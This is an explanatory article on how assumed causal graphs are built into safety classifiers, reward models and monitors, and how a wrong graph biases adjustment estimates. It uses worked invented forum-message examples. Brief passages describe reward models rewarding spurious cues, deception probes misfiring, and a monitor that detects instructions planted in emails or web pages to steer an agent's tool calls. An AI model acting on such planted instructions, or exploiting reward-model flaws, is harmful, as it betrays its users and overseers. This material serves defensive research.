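# Building assumed causal structure into safety classifiers, reward models and monitors when the structure may be wrong

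## Causal graphs in safety classifiers, reward models and monitors, and how they can be wrong

AI developers train additional models to keep their main ones safe. A safety classifier sorts messages into harmful and harmless. A reward model learns from human preferences, and developers use its scores to train another model. A monitor checks an AI model's inputs, reasoning or actions and flags or blocks unsafe ones. Because all three learn from examples, they can come to rely on spurious features, which correlate with the label in the training data but are not reasons for it.

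A causal graph is one possible remedy. It is a diagram without loops in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly causes the second, and a missing arrow means that it does not. A developer who builds such a graph into a system decides in advance which correlations the system should ignore. But the graph is an assumption and may be misspecified, meaning that it differs from the true graph in an arrow, an arrow's direction or a variable. A system built on a misspecified graph inherits the mistake.

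### What each system can mislearn

A classifier that screens questions to a chatbot might block "How to kill a Python process", a harmless question about stopping a program. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, used benign questions of this kind to examine probes, which are small classifiers that take a language model's internal activations as input. Developers commonly take harmful training prompts from one collection and harmless ones from another, and the collections also differ in phrasing and vocabulary. A probe can then separate them by trigger words such as "kill", or by the typical form of a harmful request, without representing harm at all. Toxicity classifiers have a related weakness. Hate speech often mentions protected groups, so a classifier may treat a group's name as evidence of toxicity. *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training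 and Abstention* (2026) points out that such a classifier can penalise neutral or anti-racist posts.

A reward model takes a question with an answer and returns a number, r, meant to reflect how helpful the answer is. Developers usually fit it to pairs of answers between which a person has chosen, using the Bradley–Terry model:

P(answer 1 preferred to answer 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

This formula does not tie r to quality, so any feature that helps an answer win comparisons will push r up. Ward, Everitt and colleagues, in a post for the series *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, give the example of a person who rewards a credible-sounding summary that misses key points. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists cruder cues, including answer length, the number of paragraphs and the exclamation mark in "Sure!". Such cues are hard to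 remove because they are rarely pure noise. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that reward models typically rely on several correlated spurious features, each of which carries some signal about quality.

*Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes a monitor that reads an agent's internal state just before the agent uses a tool, estimates the risk of the next action, and then allows it, sends it for review or blocks it. Such a monitor could oversee an assistant that sends email and pays bills for its user. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) warn that probes for deception may fire on villainous personas, role-play or high-stakes vocabulary, which tend to accompany deception but are not deception themselves. A probe might therefore fire when the user asks the assistant for a villain's speech for a school play.

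### A graph for one classifier

Consider a classifier that receives messages from two discussion forums and estimates whether each message harms its readers. A developer might draw three variables and three arrows:

forum → text, forum → harmfulness, text → harmfulness

The forum affects the text because each forum has its own slang. It also affects harmfulness directly, since a sentence that is harmless on a film forum may hurt people in a support group for people who self-harm. The text itself also affects harmfulness, which is why a classifier reads the message.

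In this graph, the forum is a confounder of text and harmfulness, meaning a common cause that makes two variables correlate even if neither affects the other. The text is a mediator between forum and harmfulness, meaning a variable through which a cause acts on its effect. Whether a variable is a confounder or a mediator therefore depends on which cause and effect we are studying.

A collider is a common effect of two variables, and holding it fixed can create a correlation between them. Suppose the graph also includes whether a reader reported the message. Harmful messages attract more reports, and readers of some forums report more readily, so "reported" is a collider with arrows from both harmfulness and forum. Suppose also that forums A and B each have 1,000 messages, 100 of them harmful. Readers of forum A report 90 harmful messages and 270 harmless ones, while readers of forum B report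 60 harmful messages and 20 harmless ones. Across all messages, forum and harmfulness are uncorrelated, but among reported messages, 25% of those from forum A are harmful and 75% of those from forum B are. A developer who trains only on reported messages has held the collider fixed, perhaps without noticing, and the classifier will learn to treat forum B's slang as a sign of harm. Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, illustrates the same effect with two independent coins. Once we know that at least one shows tails, a head on one coin implies a tail on the other.

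The general rule for reading correlations off a graph is d-separation. A set of variables blocks a path if the path contains a non-collider that is in the set, or if it contains a collider and neither the collider nor anything it affects is in the set. When a set blocks every path between two variables, the two are independent among cases that have the same values for every variable in the set.

### Predicting a label and intervening on a cause

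The ordinary conditional probability P(harmful | word), which is used for prediction, is the share of harmful messages among those that happen to contain the word. P(harmful | do(word)) is the share of messages that would be harmful if someone put the word into every message. Pearl defines the do-operator through equations, one for each variable. In the forum example these are text = f(forum, u) and harmfulness = g(text, forum, v), where u and v collect all other influences. To compute the effect of do(text = t), one replaces the first equation with text = t and leaves the second unchanged.

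The two quantities can differ widely. With different invented numbers, 40% of the 1,000 messages in forum B are harmful, compared with 5% of the 1,000 in forum A. A slang word occurs in 900 messages in forum B and 100 in forum A, and within each forum the word makes no difference to whether a message is harmful.

| | Share of harmful messages |
|---|---|
| Messages that contain the word | 36.5% |
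| Messages that do not | 8.5% |
| All messages, if someone added the word to every one | 22.5% |
| All messages, if someone removed the word from every one | 22.5% |

The word does predict harm, so a classifier that relies on it is not making a statistical error, and ignoring the word would lose information as long as the mix of messages stays the same. According to Pearl, standard statistical analysis handles such tasks well while conditions remain the same. Problems arise under distribution shift, a difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it receives in use. If the members of forum A start using the word, the classifier will begin to rate their harmless messages as more likely to be harmful.

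This is why a classifier's developer may care about an interventional quantity even though nobody plans to intervene on the text. *Controlling for Unobserved Confounds in Classification Using Correlational Constraints* (2017) describes how back-door adjustment, a formula for estimating the effects of actions, can also make a text classifier robust when the link between confounder and label changes. Ding, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification*, even call the graph behind their own classifier "non-causal". In such work the graph serves as a hypothesis about which relationships will hold in other settings, and that hypothesis can also be wrong.

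### Where a developer can build the graph in

Developers can build an assumed causal graph into a system through an adjustment formula applied at prediction time. Ding and colleagues work with clinical notes from two sources, a pain clinic's patients and an intensive care unit. The share of notes that document drug abuse is 41.1% in the first source and 19.8% in the second, so wording typical of the first source becomes a misleading sign of drug abuse. Their graph treats the source as a cause of both the text and the label, and their formula averages the prediction over the possible sources.

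A developer can also act earlier, by adding to the training loss a penalty that grows as the model's output depends more on a feature that the graph marks as spurious. Many such penalties aim for counterfactual invariance, which means that the prediction would be the same if a given attribute of the input, and nothing else, had been different. Another version, invariant risk minimization, looks for a representation of the input whose relation to the label is the same in every environment, for instance in every forum. *Finding Valid Adjustments under Non-ignorability with Minimal DAG Knowledge* (Shah, Shanmugam and Ahuja, 2021) instead uses that method to search for variables that are safe to adjust for.

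Developers can also encode the graph in generated training pairs, without changing the model or its training objective. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) uses pairs of texts that share any surrounding frame and differ only in the span that decides the label. Developers make the causal assumption when they choose that span. In an example from Wang and colleagues, "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a bread" have the same form, so the form cannot predict the label within the pair.

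In a reward model, the graph may shape the architecture. In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) assume that spurious and non-spurious hidden variables generate the text, and train the reward model on an estimate of the non-spurious ones. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) similarly splits the model's internal representation into a causal and a non-causal part.

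Lastly, a monitor's decision rule can be based on a causal graph of what should drive an agent's actions. In *AttriGuard* (2026), the user's instruction should be the main cause of each tool call, while outside content such as web pages or emails should supply only evidence and parameters, like the amount on an invoice. An attacker who plants instructions in that content makes it the decisive cause. The monitor therefore checks whether the user's task would still justify the call if the outside content could not direct the agent.

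A developer can reread and correct a wrong causal assumption in a formula or a decision rule, but an assumption built into training pairs, a penalty or an architecture has shaped the model's weights, and correcting it generally means training again.

### The errors a graph can contain

Each of the following errors can occur in the forum example.

| Error | What the developer assumes | What is true |
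|---|---|---|
| Missing arrow | The forum affects harm only through the text | The forum's readership matters as well |
| Extra arrow | The forum also affects harm directly | The forum acts only through the text |
| Reversed arrow | The forum shapes the text | Moderators move messages to another forum because of their wording |
| Unmeasured common cause | Text and harm share no cause except the forum | A news event changes both what people write and how much it hurts |
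| Faulty measurement | The annotator's label is the harmfulness | The label also depends on the writer's dialect and the annotator's beliefs |

*DAG With Omitted Objects Displayed (DAGWOOD)* (Haber, Wood and colleagues, 2020) gives a mechanical way to find many of these errors. The analyst starts from the graph that an analysis implies, tries adding an arrow in either direction or a hidden common cause between each pair of variables, and then tries reversing the existing arrows. The analyst keeps every altered graph that has no loops and changes either the variables one must adjust for or the number of causal paths from cause to outcome. Even a graph with only a cause, an outcome and one confounder yields several rivals. There may be another common cause, the outcome may affect the supposed cause, or the "confounder" may be a mediator or a collider. For example, the forum is a collider if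 moderators move messages because of both their wording and the harm they have done.

The procedure adds and reverses arrows but does not delete them, so it will not reveal an extra one. *Drawing and Analyzing Causal DAGs with DAGitty* (2015), the manual of a program for drawing causal graphs, explains that people add extra arrows when they ask whether one variable has any effect on another and forget that an arrow stands for a direct effect. Unmeasured common causes are harder to catch because the list of candidates is endless. But *Can large language models build causal graphs?* (2023) defines a graph as causal only if it contains all common causes of every pair of its variables. Authors often mark a suspected hidden common cause with a double-headed arrow.

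Faulty measurement is a different kind of error, because it can occur even when every arrow between the concepts is right. Bollen and Pearl (2012), in *Eight Myths About Causality and Structural Equation Models*, use an extra equation to separate a concept from its indicator. Here that equation would be label = a + b × harmfulness + e, where e contains everything else that affects the label. If e varies with dialect or forum, the graph is missing a cause of the label. For example, *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes an experiment by Sap and colleagues in which annotators became less likely to call a tweet offensive once they knew its likely dialect. Replacing the annotators with a language model does not remove the problem. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) treats such models as measuring instruments and tests whether their rating of a hateful sentence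 changes when only the name of the target group is changed.

### Why a missing arrow is the stronger assumption

In a linear version of the forum example, harmfulness = a × text + b × forum + e. A developer who draws the arrow from forum to harmfulness estimates b from the data, and the estimate can take any value, including one close to zero. Leaving the arrow out fixes b at exactly zero, regardless of the data. Bollen and Pearl therefore call the arrow a weak assumption and its absence a strong one.

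The arrows missing from a causal graph make it possible to draw conclusions, so errors in them do a lot of damage. Drawing every arrow is not a cautious alternative. Bollen and Pearl show a model of four variables with all possible arrows and with correlations among all the omitted influences. It represents nearly total ignorance, and none of its effects can be estimated from data. Leaving out an arrow means ruling out a dependency, and Padh, Li and colleagues (2025) observe in *Your Assumed DAG is Wrong and Here's How To Deal With It* that domain experts hesitate to do this with certainty.

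### Why data often cannot choose between graphs

One might hope to let the data decide. The obstacle is Markov equivalence: two graphs are Markov equivalent if they can produce exactly the same probability distributions. Verma and Pearl (1990), in *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models*, start from three variables in a row. Suppose for a moment that the forum has no direct link to harmfulness. Then consider these graphs:

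- forum → text → harmfulness
- forum ← text ← harmfulness
- forum ← text → harmfulness
- forum → text ← harmfulness

By the rules of probability, P(forum) × P(text | forum) = P(text) × P(forum | text), so anyone who has the probabilities for the first graph can compute those for the second and third. All three graphs imply that forum and harmfulness are independent among messages with the same text. The last graph, which has a collider, instead implies that forum and harmfulness are independent overall. More generally, Verma and Pearl proved that two graphs are equivalent exactly when they have the same links, whatever their direction, and the same colliders whose two causes are not linked.

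If the link between forum and harmfulness is restored, every pair of variables is linked, so no collider of the required kind can exist and all six loop-free ways of directing the arrows are equivalent. Even a developer who is sure that text affects harmfulness is left with three graphs that fit any data equally well. The forum is a confounder in one, a mediator in another and a collider in the third. If the aim is to estimate the whole effect of the text, adjusting for the forum is right only when it is a confounder.

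Larger graphs do have testable consequences, because their missing arrows jointly imply independences that data can contradict. But *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) notes that the number of possible graphs grows super-exponentially with the number of variables, from 25 for three variables to 29,281 for five. Algorithms that search among these graphs must also assume that no independence in the data is a coincidence, and they generally return a class of equivalent graphs that more data of the same kind cannot distinguish. Pearl writes that the influence of prior beliefs in a Bayesian analysis tends to fade as the sample grows, whereas sensitivity to a causal assumption remains substantial at any sample size.

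An experiment, or knowledge of how the data came about, can distinguish between causal graphs that fit the same data. For example, a server log showing that messages stay where people first posted them would rule out the forum as a collider, but it would leave open whether people wrote to suit the forum or chose a forum to suit what they had written.

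## Back-door adjustment when the graph is wrong

Back-door adjustment estimates the effect of a cause by comparing cases that have equal values of the confounders and then averaging the comparisons. The developer uses the graph to identify the confounders, so a misspecified graph can lead them to adjust for the wrong variables. The size of the resulting bias depends heavily on the kind of error, and ranges from almost nothing to more than the true effect.

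### The criterion and the formula

Statisticians call the cause x the treatment and the variable it may affect, y, the outcome. In most of the examples below, the treatment is a phrase in a message and the outcome is harm to readers. A back-door path is a path between the two that has an arrow pointing into the treatment. Such a path can make treatment and outcome correlate even if the treatment does nothing. In the version that Shah and colleagues give, a set of variables Z satisfies the back-door criterion if

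- no variable in Z is a direct or indirect effect of the treatment, and
- Z blocks every back-door path between treatment and outcome.

For any such set, the following formula holds:

P(y | do(x)) = Σz P(y | x, z) P(z)

The sum runs over all combinations of values z that the variables in Z can take. The ordinary conditional probability P(y | x) is a sum of the same terms, P(y | x, z), weighted by P(z | x), the share of cases with x that have each z. The adjustment formula weights them by P(z) instead, the share of all cases that have each z. This removes the effect of x occurring more often with some values of z than with others.

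The formula needs data on x at every value of z. If a phrase never occurs in forum A, nobody can estimate how harmful it is there. Large adjustment sets make this worse, since 20 yes-or-no variables have more than a million combinations of values. In *Probably approximately correct high-dimensional causal effect estimation given a valid adjustment set* (2024), Choo, Squires and colleagues therefore look for small sets, and accept a slightly wrong set if it reduces sampling error by more than the bias it adds.

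### Two graphs that fit the same data

Suppose forums A and B supply equal numbers of messages. In forum A, 20% of messages are harmful and 20% contain a certain phrase. In forum B, both shares are 80%. Within each forum, a message is equally likely to be harmful with or without the phrase.

| | With the phrase | Harmful among these | Without the phrase | Harmful among these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
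| Forum A | 200 | 40 | 800 | 160 |
| Forum B | 800 | 640 | 200 | 160 |
| Both | 1,000 | 680 | 1,000 | 320 |

If the forum causes both the phrase and the harm, it is a confounder and the developer should adjust for it. With the phrase, the back-door formula gives 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5. It also gives 0.5 without the phrase, so the phrase has no effect on harm.

Now suppose that the site sorts messages automatically and sends most of those with the phrase to forum B, whose readers are more vulnerable. The phrase affects which forum a message goes to, and the forum affects the chance of harm, so the forum is a mediator. There is no back-door path, so the correct adjustment set Z is empty. The effect of the phrase is 0.68 − 0.32 = 0.36, which means that adding it to a message would more than double the chance that the message hurts someone.

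The two graphs are Markov equivalent, so the data cannot distinguish them. A developer who assumes the wrong one gets an estimate that is 0.36 too high or too low, and the usual measures of uncertainty do not reflect this error. With these 2,000 messages, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.04 to 0.04 with adjustment and from about 0.32 to 0.40 without it. Both intervals assume the graph is right and account only for sampling error.

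### Omitting a confounder

Linear models make it possible to compare the errors on one scale. Let x now be a score for how much slang a message contains, y a score for how much it hurts readers, and u the writer's distress, which the developer has not measured. Rescale all three to have mean 0 and variance 1, and suppose that

x = a·u + e₁
y = τ·x + b·u + e₂

Here τ is the true effect, and the error terms e₁ and e₂ are independent of u and of each other. A regression of y on x alone has the slope Cov(x, y) / Var(x). Since Var(x) = 1, this equals

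Cov(x, τ·x + b·u + e₂) = τ + b·Cov(x, u) = τ + ab

The bias is therefore ab, the product of the coefficients on the two arrows that leave the omitted confounder. The two-forum example has the same structure. Forum B's share is 0.6 higher among messages with the phrase than among those without it, and its rate of harm is 0.6 higher than forum A's, so the bias is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36.

Because the bias depends on the product of a confounder's two links, it is small when either link is weak, even if the other is strong. The product can be positive or negative, so biases from different confounders can cancel, in which case adjusting for only one of them makes the estimate worse.

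Similar algebra gives the bias from the other errors in this section. In the table, a, b, c and d are the coefficients of the arrows along the path, in order from treatment to outcome, and all variables again have variance 1. The true effect is zero in every row except the mediator row, where it is ab.

| Error | Path between treatment x and outcome y | Bias | Bias if all coefficients are 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
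| Omitting a confounder | x ← u → y | ab | 0.25 |
| Adjusting for a mediator | x → m → y | −ab | −0.25 |
| Adjusting for a common effect of treatment and outcome | x → s ← y | −ab / (1 − a²) | −0.33 |
| Adjusting for a common effect of the treatment and a hidden cause of the outcome | x → s ← u → y | −abc / (1 − a²) | −0.17 |
| Adjusting for the middle of an M-shaped path | x ← u → m ← w → y | −abcd / (1 − (ab)²) | −0.07 |

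Collider bias can be larger or much smaller than the bias from an omitted confounder. Each additional arrow on the path multiplies the bias by another number below one.

### Adjusting for a mediator

A developer who adjusts for a mediator blocks part of the effect they want to measure. In the sorted-messages version of the forum example, adjusting for the forum removes the whole effect. Cinelli, Forney and Pearl (2022), in *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls*, point out that adjusting for a consequence of the mediator also blocks part of the effect. Suppose the forum's moderators attach a warning label to many of its messages, and the developer adjusts for the label instead of the forum. If all coefficients are 0.5, the estimate is 0.20, while the true effect is 0.25.

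Sometimes a developer wants only the direct effect, for instance to learn whether a phrase hurts readers apart from the forum it leads to. Holding the mediator fixed is then the right approach, but it fails if the mediator and the outcome share a hidden cause, because the mediator is also a collider on the path through that cause. Cinelli and colleagues use this to explain why infants of smokers die more often than infants of non-smokers overall, but less often among infants with low birth weight. Smoking can lower birth weight, but so can other dangers such as birth defects or malnutrition. If a non-smoker's baby is underweight, one of these other causes is likely to be present, and it may be more deadly than smoking. Holding birth weight fixed can therefore make smoking look protective.

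### Adjusting for a collider

The largest bias in the table comes from adjusting for a variable that both treatment and outcome affect. The number of reader reports is an example, if people report messages both for their slang and for the harm they do. In a linear model with normally distributed variables, the bias is the same whether the developer includes the number of reports in a regression or selects only cases with one particular number of reports.

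When the collider is binary and the analyst keeps only cases with one of its values, the bias may be zero. *Relationship between Collider Bias and Interactions on the Log-Additive Scale* (2023) shows that this depends on whether the two causes interact, meaning that one changes the factor by which the other multiplies the collider's probability. In the earlier example, harm made a report three times as likely in forum A and 27 times as likely in forum B. If readers of forum B had reported 180 harmless messages instead of 20, the factor would have been three there too. Then 25% of the reported messages from each forum would have been harmful, so forum B's slang would not have predicted harm in the classifier's training data.

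Adjusting for a variable can bias an estimate even if the variable was fixed before the treatment occurred. The M-shaped path in the last row of the table is an example. Suppose that a writer's age affects both their slang and which forum they join, while a recent personal crisis affects both which forum they join and how much their messages hurt others. The forum affects neither slang nor harm. Without adjustment, the forum is a collider that blocks the path, and the estimate is right. Adjusting for the forum opens the path, since a young writer in a forum that mostly attracts older people is more likely to have joined because of a crisis.

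Selecting data can have the same effect as adjusting. *Complementary strengths of the Neyman-Rubin and graphical causal frameworks* (2025) describes research on the effects of preterm delivery that includes only mothers without diabetes. This restriction can open such a path because the mother's socioeconomic status may influence both diabetes and preterm delivery.

### How much M-bias matters

Many statisticians recommend adjusting for everything measured before the treatment. Pearl has long disagreed with them over M-shaped paths, and a recurring example is whether a study of smoking and lung cancer should adjust for seat-belt use. Pearl argued that it should not, because seat-belt use may reflect both an attitude towards social norms, which also affects smoking, and a separate attitude towards health and safety, which also affects cancer.

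Ding and Miratrix (2014), in *To Adjust or Not to Adjust?*, derived the M-bias formula in the table and concluded that the problem is usually minor. With all four coefficients at 0.2, the bias is only −0.0016. They also doubted that a pure M is common. In the seat-belt example, income or family background probably influences both attitudes, and an attitude towards health probably influences smoking directly. If the two hidden causes correlate, leaving out the middle variable also produces bias. With that correlation and all coefficients at 0.2, adjusting reduces the bias by 29%. Adjusting helps much more if the middle variable is a confounder as well as a collider. With all six coefficients at 0.2, the bias is 0.056 without adjustment and −0.0017 with it.

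Pearl (2015), in *Comment on Ding and Miratrix*, accepted the algebra but rejected the conclusion. Pearl compared the bias from adjusting in a pure M with the bias from not adjusting when the hidden causes are correlated. The reported ratios are 21–33% for coefficients of 0.2 to 0.3, and 94–137% for coefficients of 0.6 to 0.7. These figures appear to contain an error, because they match a denominator of 1 − bc instead of 1 − (bc)². With the square restored, the ratios are 20–30% and 69–92%, which still supports the claim that the two biases are comparable when the links are strong.

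Pearl also objected that Ding and Miratrix had mostly considered positive coefficients, for which M-bias and confounding partly cancel. The two add up if the hidden causes correlate positively but affect the middle variable in opposite directions. In *Reply to Professor Pearl’s Comment* (2015), Ding and Miratrix agreed that adjusting then makes the estimate worse, though by less than 20% when all the correlations have size 0.2. They had found no such combination of signs among the published examples of M-bias they surveyed.

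Thoemmes (2015), in *M-bias, Butterfly Bias, and Butterfly Bias with Correlated Causes*, computed both biases for millions of combinations of positive and negative coefficients.

| Structure | Adjusting reduces bias by at least 0.05 | Little difference | Adjusting increases bias by at least 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| M with correlated hidden causes | 6% | 81% | 13% |
| M whose middle variable is also a confounder | 62.5% | 32.5% | 5% |
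| Both complications together | 50% | 41% | 9% |

In the most general structure, adjusting seldom increased bias, but when it did, the average increase was 2.42, about ten times the average reduction in the cases where adjusting helped. Combinations of coefficients in which the variables almost determine one another probably account for the large average increase. The percentages also describe a grid of possible coefficients, and nobody knows how often each combination occurs in practice.

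On this evidence, adjusting for a variable that clearly precedes the treatment is a reasonable default if the developer suspects that the variable is a confounder. This default does not extend to variables that the treatment may have affected, such as a message's forum if moderators or software can move messages. *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024), a textbook, recommends a narrower rule: adjust only for earlier variables that directly or indirectly cause the treatment, the outcome or both. This rule excludes the middle variable of a pure M. However, it assumes that adjusting for measured variables can remove all confounding. When some confounding remains, the rule allows adjustment for another kind of harmful variable.

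### Amplifying a bias that is already there

Suppose that some phones suggest a slang phrase as people type. The suggestion makes the phrase more common and has no other influence on harm. Econometricians call such a variable an instrument. It is measured before the treatment and correlates with both treatment and outcome, so it looks like a confounder. Adjusting for it does no harm if there is no confounding, apart from making the estimate less precise. But if the writer's distress is an unmeasured confounder that creates a bias of ab, adjusting for the instrument increases this to

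ab / (1 − c²)

where c is the effect of the instrument on the treatment. Pearl (2012), in *On a Class of Bias-Amplifying Variables that Endanger Effect Estimates*, derives this formula and credits the discovery to earlier work by economists. With all coefficients at 0.5, the bias grows from 0.25 to 0.33. With c = 0.8 it reaches 0.69.

This happens because slang varies between messages partly due to phones' suggestions, which have nothing to do with harm, and partly due to distress. Comparing only messages from phones with the same suggestions removes the first source of variation, so distress accounts for a larger share of what is left.

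Few variables are perfect instruments. If the suggestion also affects harm directly, leaving it out adds its own confounding bias, and adjusting for it becomes worthwhile once that direct effect is large enough. With the other coefficients at 0.5, Pearl's condition puts the threshold at about 0.17. Data cannot always show which side of the threshold a variable is on. Pearl notes that when the confounder is hidden and the treatment is continuous, any data that fit the instrument graph also fit a graph in which the variable causes both treatment and outcome.

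The formula for amplification is exact only in linear models. *Instrumental variables as bias amplifiers with general outcome and confounding* (2017) proves that amplification also occurs in a wide class of other models, and gives exceptions. *Causal Simulation Experiments* (2020) warns that choosing adjustment variables by how well they predict the treatment, as some software does, favours the variables that amplify bias most, those with a strong link to the treatment and a weak one to the outcome. Using the variable as an instrument instead of adjusting for it does not fully avoid the problem. Huang and McCartan (2026), in *Relative Bias Under Imperfect Identification in Observational Causal Inference*, find that unmeasured confounding also amplifies errors in the assumptions behind that method.

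### Why extra arrows do less damage than missing ones

A developer's graph may contain every arrow of the true graph and some extra ones. Any set that satisfies the back-door criterion in the developer's graph then also satisfies it in the true graph, because the true graph has no additional paths to block or effects of the treatment to avoid. Extra arrows may lead the developer to adjust for more variables than necessary, which makes the estimate less precise. Extra arrows from hidden variables may leave no valid set, but the developer can still compute a range for the effect. In one experiment in *Uncertainty-aware Causal Decision Making via Effect Bound Decomposition* (2026), extra arrows widened that range without excluding the correct one.

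Missing arrows give no such protection, because the true graph may contain back-door paths that the developer never considered. When a graph allows several valid adjustment sets, a developer can guard against this by choosing the one that stays valid in the most alternative graphs. *Model-oriented Graph Distances via Partially Ordered Sets* (2025) gives an example with two covariates measured before the treatment. Adjusting for either one is enough under the assumed graph, but adjusting for both remains valid in more of the graphs that contain an additional arrow or hidden common cause.

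Omitting an arrow also causes limited error when the dependence it represents is weak. Choo and colleagues prove that if a developer drops some variables from a valid adjustment set, the error in P(y | do(x)) is at most ε/α. Here ε measures how far the treatment is from being independent of the dropped variables among cases with the same values of the kept ones, and α is the smallest probability of the treatment at any value of the kept ones. In the two-forum example, ε is 0.6 and α is 0.5, so the bound is 1.2, which is useless because a probability can't be off by more than 1. If the phrase instead appeared in 49% of forum A's messages and 51% of forum B's, ε would be 0.02 and the bound 0.04, while the actual error from ignoring the forum would be 0.006.

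A reversed arrow is both an extra arrow and a missing one, so comparing extra arrows with missing ones gives no reason to worry less about reversed arrows, like the one that changed the effect of the phrase from 0 to 0.36.

### A test on image classifiers

Drenkow, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *Causality-Driven Audits of Model Robustness*, measured how missing or extra arrows in a graph affect an audit that relies on it. The audit estimates how much each property of an image, such as noise, blur or contrast, changes a classifier's accuracy. These properties tend to occur together in real photographs, so comparing blurred images with sharp ones mixes the effect of blur with the effects of the other properties. The auditors therefore draw a graph of the properties and use it to choose what to adjust for.

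The test used ten random graphs of five properties each, with a 50% chance of an arrow between each pair. The researchers distorted 50,000 photographs according to each graph and ran three classifiers on them. Because they controlled the distortions, they could set one property to a chosen value, generate the images again and observe that property's true effect. One step of distortion typically lowered accuracy by about five percentage points, and in the worst case by almost 29. With the correct graph, the audit's average error was between 0.76 and 0.91 points, depending on the classifier.

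The researchers then deleted or added up to one, two or four arrows at random, repeated each change five times and recorded how much the error grew. The ranges below cover the three classifiers.

| Change to the graph | Mean increase in error (percentage points) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| One arrow deleted | 0.04–0.07 | 0.44–0.50 |
| Two arrows deleted | 0.16–0.21 | 0.73–0.79 |
| Four arrows deleted | 0.38–0.44 | 1.0–1.3 |
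| One arrow added | 0.02–0.03 | 0.10–0.11 |
| Two arrows added | 0.02–0.03 | 0.13 |
| Four arrows added | 0.02–0.04 | 0.11–0.14 |

Drenkow and colleagues conclude that the audit is robust to errors in the graph. The theory predicts this for extra arrows, since the researchers added them to the true graph without creating loops and had measured every property. The small remaining increases are presumably estimation noise.

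Missing arrows are more worrying. Deleting four raised the average error by about half, and the standard deviation was about three times the mean increase, so some estimates worsened by much more than the average. For one combination of graph and classifier, the error averaged over all five properties rose from 1.2 to 2.8 points. For others it fell slightly, perhaps because errors happened to cancel. An auditor who has only one graph and doesn't know the true effects cannot tell whether missing arrows have raised or lowered the error.

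The test conditions were also favourable. A random graph of this kind has about five arrows among its properties, so deleting four leaves it nearly empty, and an audit based on an empty graph adjusts for nothing. The error stayed small even then, which suggests that the simulated images contained little confounding. The same mistake would cause a much larger error in data like the two-forum example, where a plain comparison is off by 36 percentage points. The auditors also knew the exact level of every distortion, whereas the developer of a text classifier can rarely measure a writer's distress at all.

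The researchers did not reverse any arrows either. Hu and van der Pas (2025), in *Selecting valid adjustment sets with uncertain causal graphs*, point out that algorithms that learn graphs from data get the direction of an arrow wrong more often than they miss one. In their simulations with random graphs of six to nine variables, pairs of graphs with fewer differences shared more of their valid adjustment sets on average. But the number of differences is a poor guide to any single case, since one reversed arrow changed the right answer in the two-forum example.

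## Front-door adjustment when the graph is wrong

Back-door adjustment fails when nobody has measured the confounder, such as the distress of a message's writer. Front-door adjustment, which Pearl proposed in 1995, can sometimes still recover the effect by following it through a measured mediator. But the developer must assume that several arrows are absent from the graph, and the most consequential is usually the one from the treatment directly to the outcome.

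### The three conditions and the formula

Suppose that a site's ranking software displays messages with a certain phrase more prominently, and that prominent messages hurt more readers. Distressed writers use the phrase more often, and their messages are also more hurtful for other reasons. The graph is

phrase → prominence → harm
phrase ← distress → harm

Bellemare, Bloem and Wexler (2024), in *The Paper of How*, set out the conditions under which a mediator can stand in for the missing data on distress:

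1. The treatment affects the outcome only through the mediator.
2. There is no unblocked back-door path between treatment and mediator.
3. Holding the treatment fixed blocks every back-door path between mediator and outcome.

In the example, the phrase must cause harm only by making the message prominent. Distress must affect prominence only through the phrase, since a separate influence would break both the second and the third condition. Nothing else, such as a news event, may affect both prominence and harm.

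The formula follows in two steps. Since nothing confounds treatment and mediator, the effect of the first on the second is an ordinary conditional probability:

P(m | do(x)) = P(m | x)

The mediator and the outcome do have a back-door path, prominence ← phrase ← distress → harm, but the phrase blocks it. The back-door formula therefore applies, with the treatment as the adjustment variable:

P(y | do(m)) = Σx′ P(y | m, x′) P(x′)

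Because the treatment acts only through the mediator, one can chain the two steps together:

P(y | do(x)) = Σm P(m | x) Σx′ P(y | m, x′) P(x′)

Here x′ runs over all values of the treatment, whichever value x the developer is asking about. Take 2,000 invented messages, half of them with the phrase:

| | Prominent | Harmful among these | Not prominent | Harmful among these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the phrase | 800 | 400 | 200 | 60 |
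| Without the phrase | 200 | 60 | 800 | 80 |

The chance of harm would be 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.4 if every message were made prominent, and 0.2 if none were. The phrase raises the chance of prominence from 0.2 to 0.8, so the chance of harm is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.36 with the phrase and 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.24 without it. The phrase's effect on harm is the difference, 0.36 − 0.24 = 0.12, while a plain comparison of messages with and without the phrase gives 0.46 − 0.14 = 0.32.

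Like back-door adjustment, the calculation needs data in every group, which here means all four.

In a linear model, front-door adjustment takes two regressions. First, we regress the mediator on the treatment to get the treatment's coefficient, a. Then we regress the outcome on both the mediator and the treatment to get the mediator's coefficient, b. The estimated effect of the treatment on the outcome is a × b.

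### An effect that bypasses the mediator

The plain comparison in the table is 0.20 higher than the front-door estimate, and front-door adjustment attributes the whole difference to distress. But suppose that distress plays no part and that the phrase itself hurts readers, as well as making messages prominent. The effect estimated from the same 2,000 messages would then be 0.32. Any data on these three variables fit both graphs equally well, so we cannot test the first condition with such data alone.

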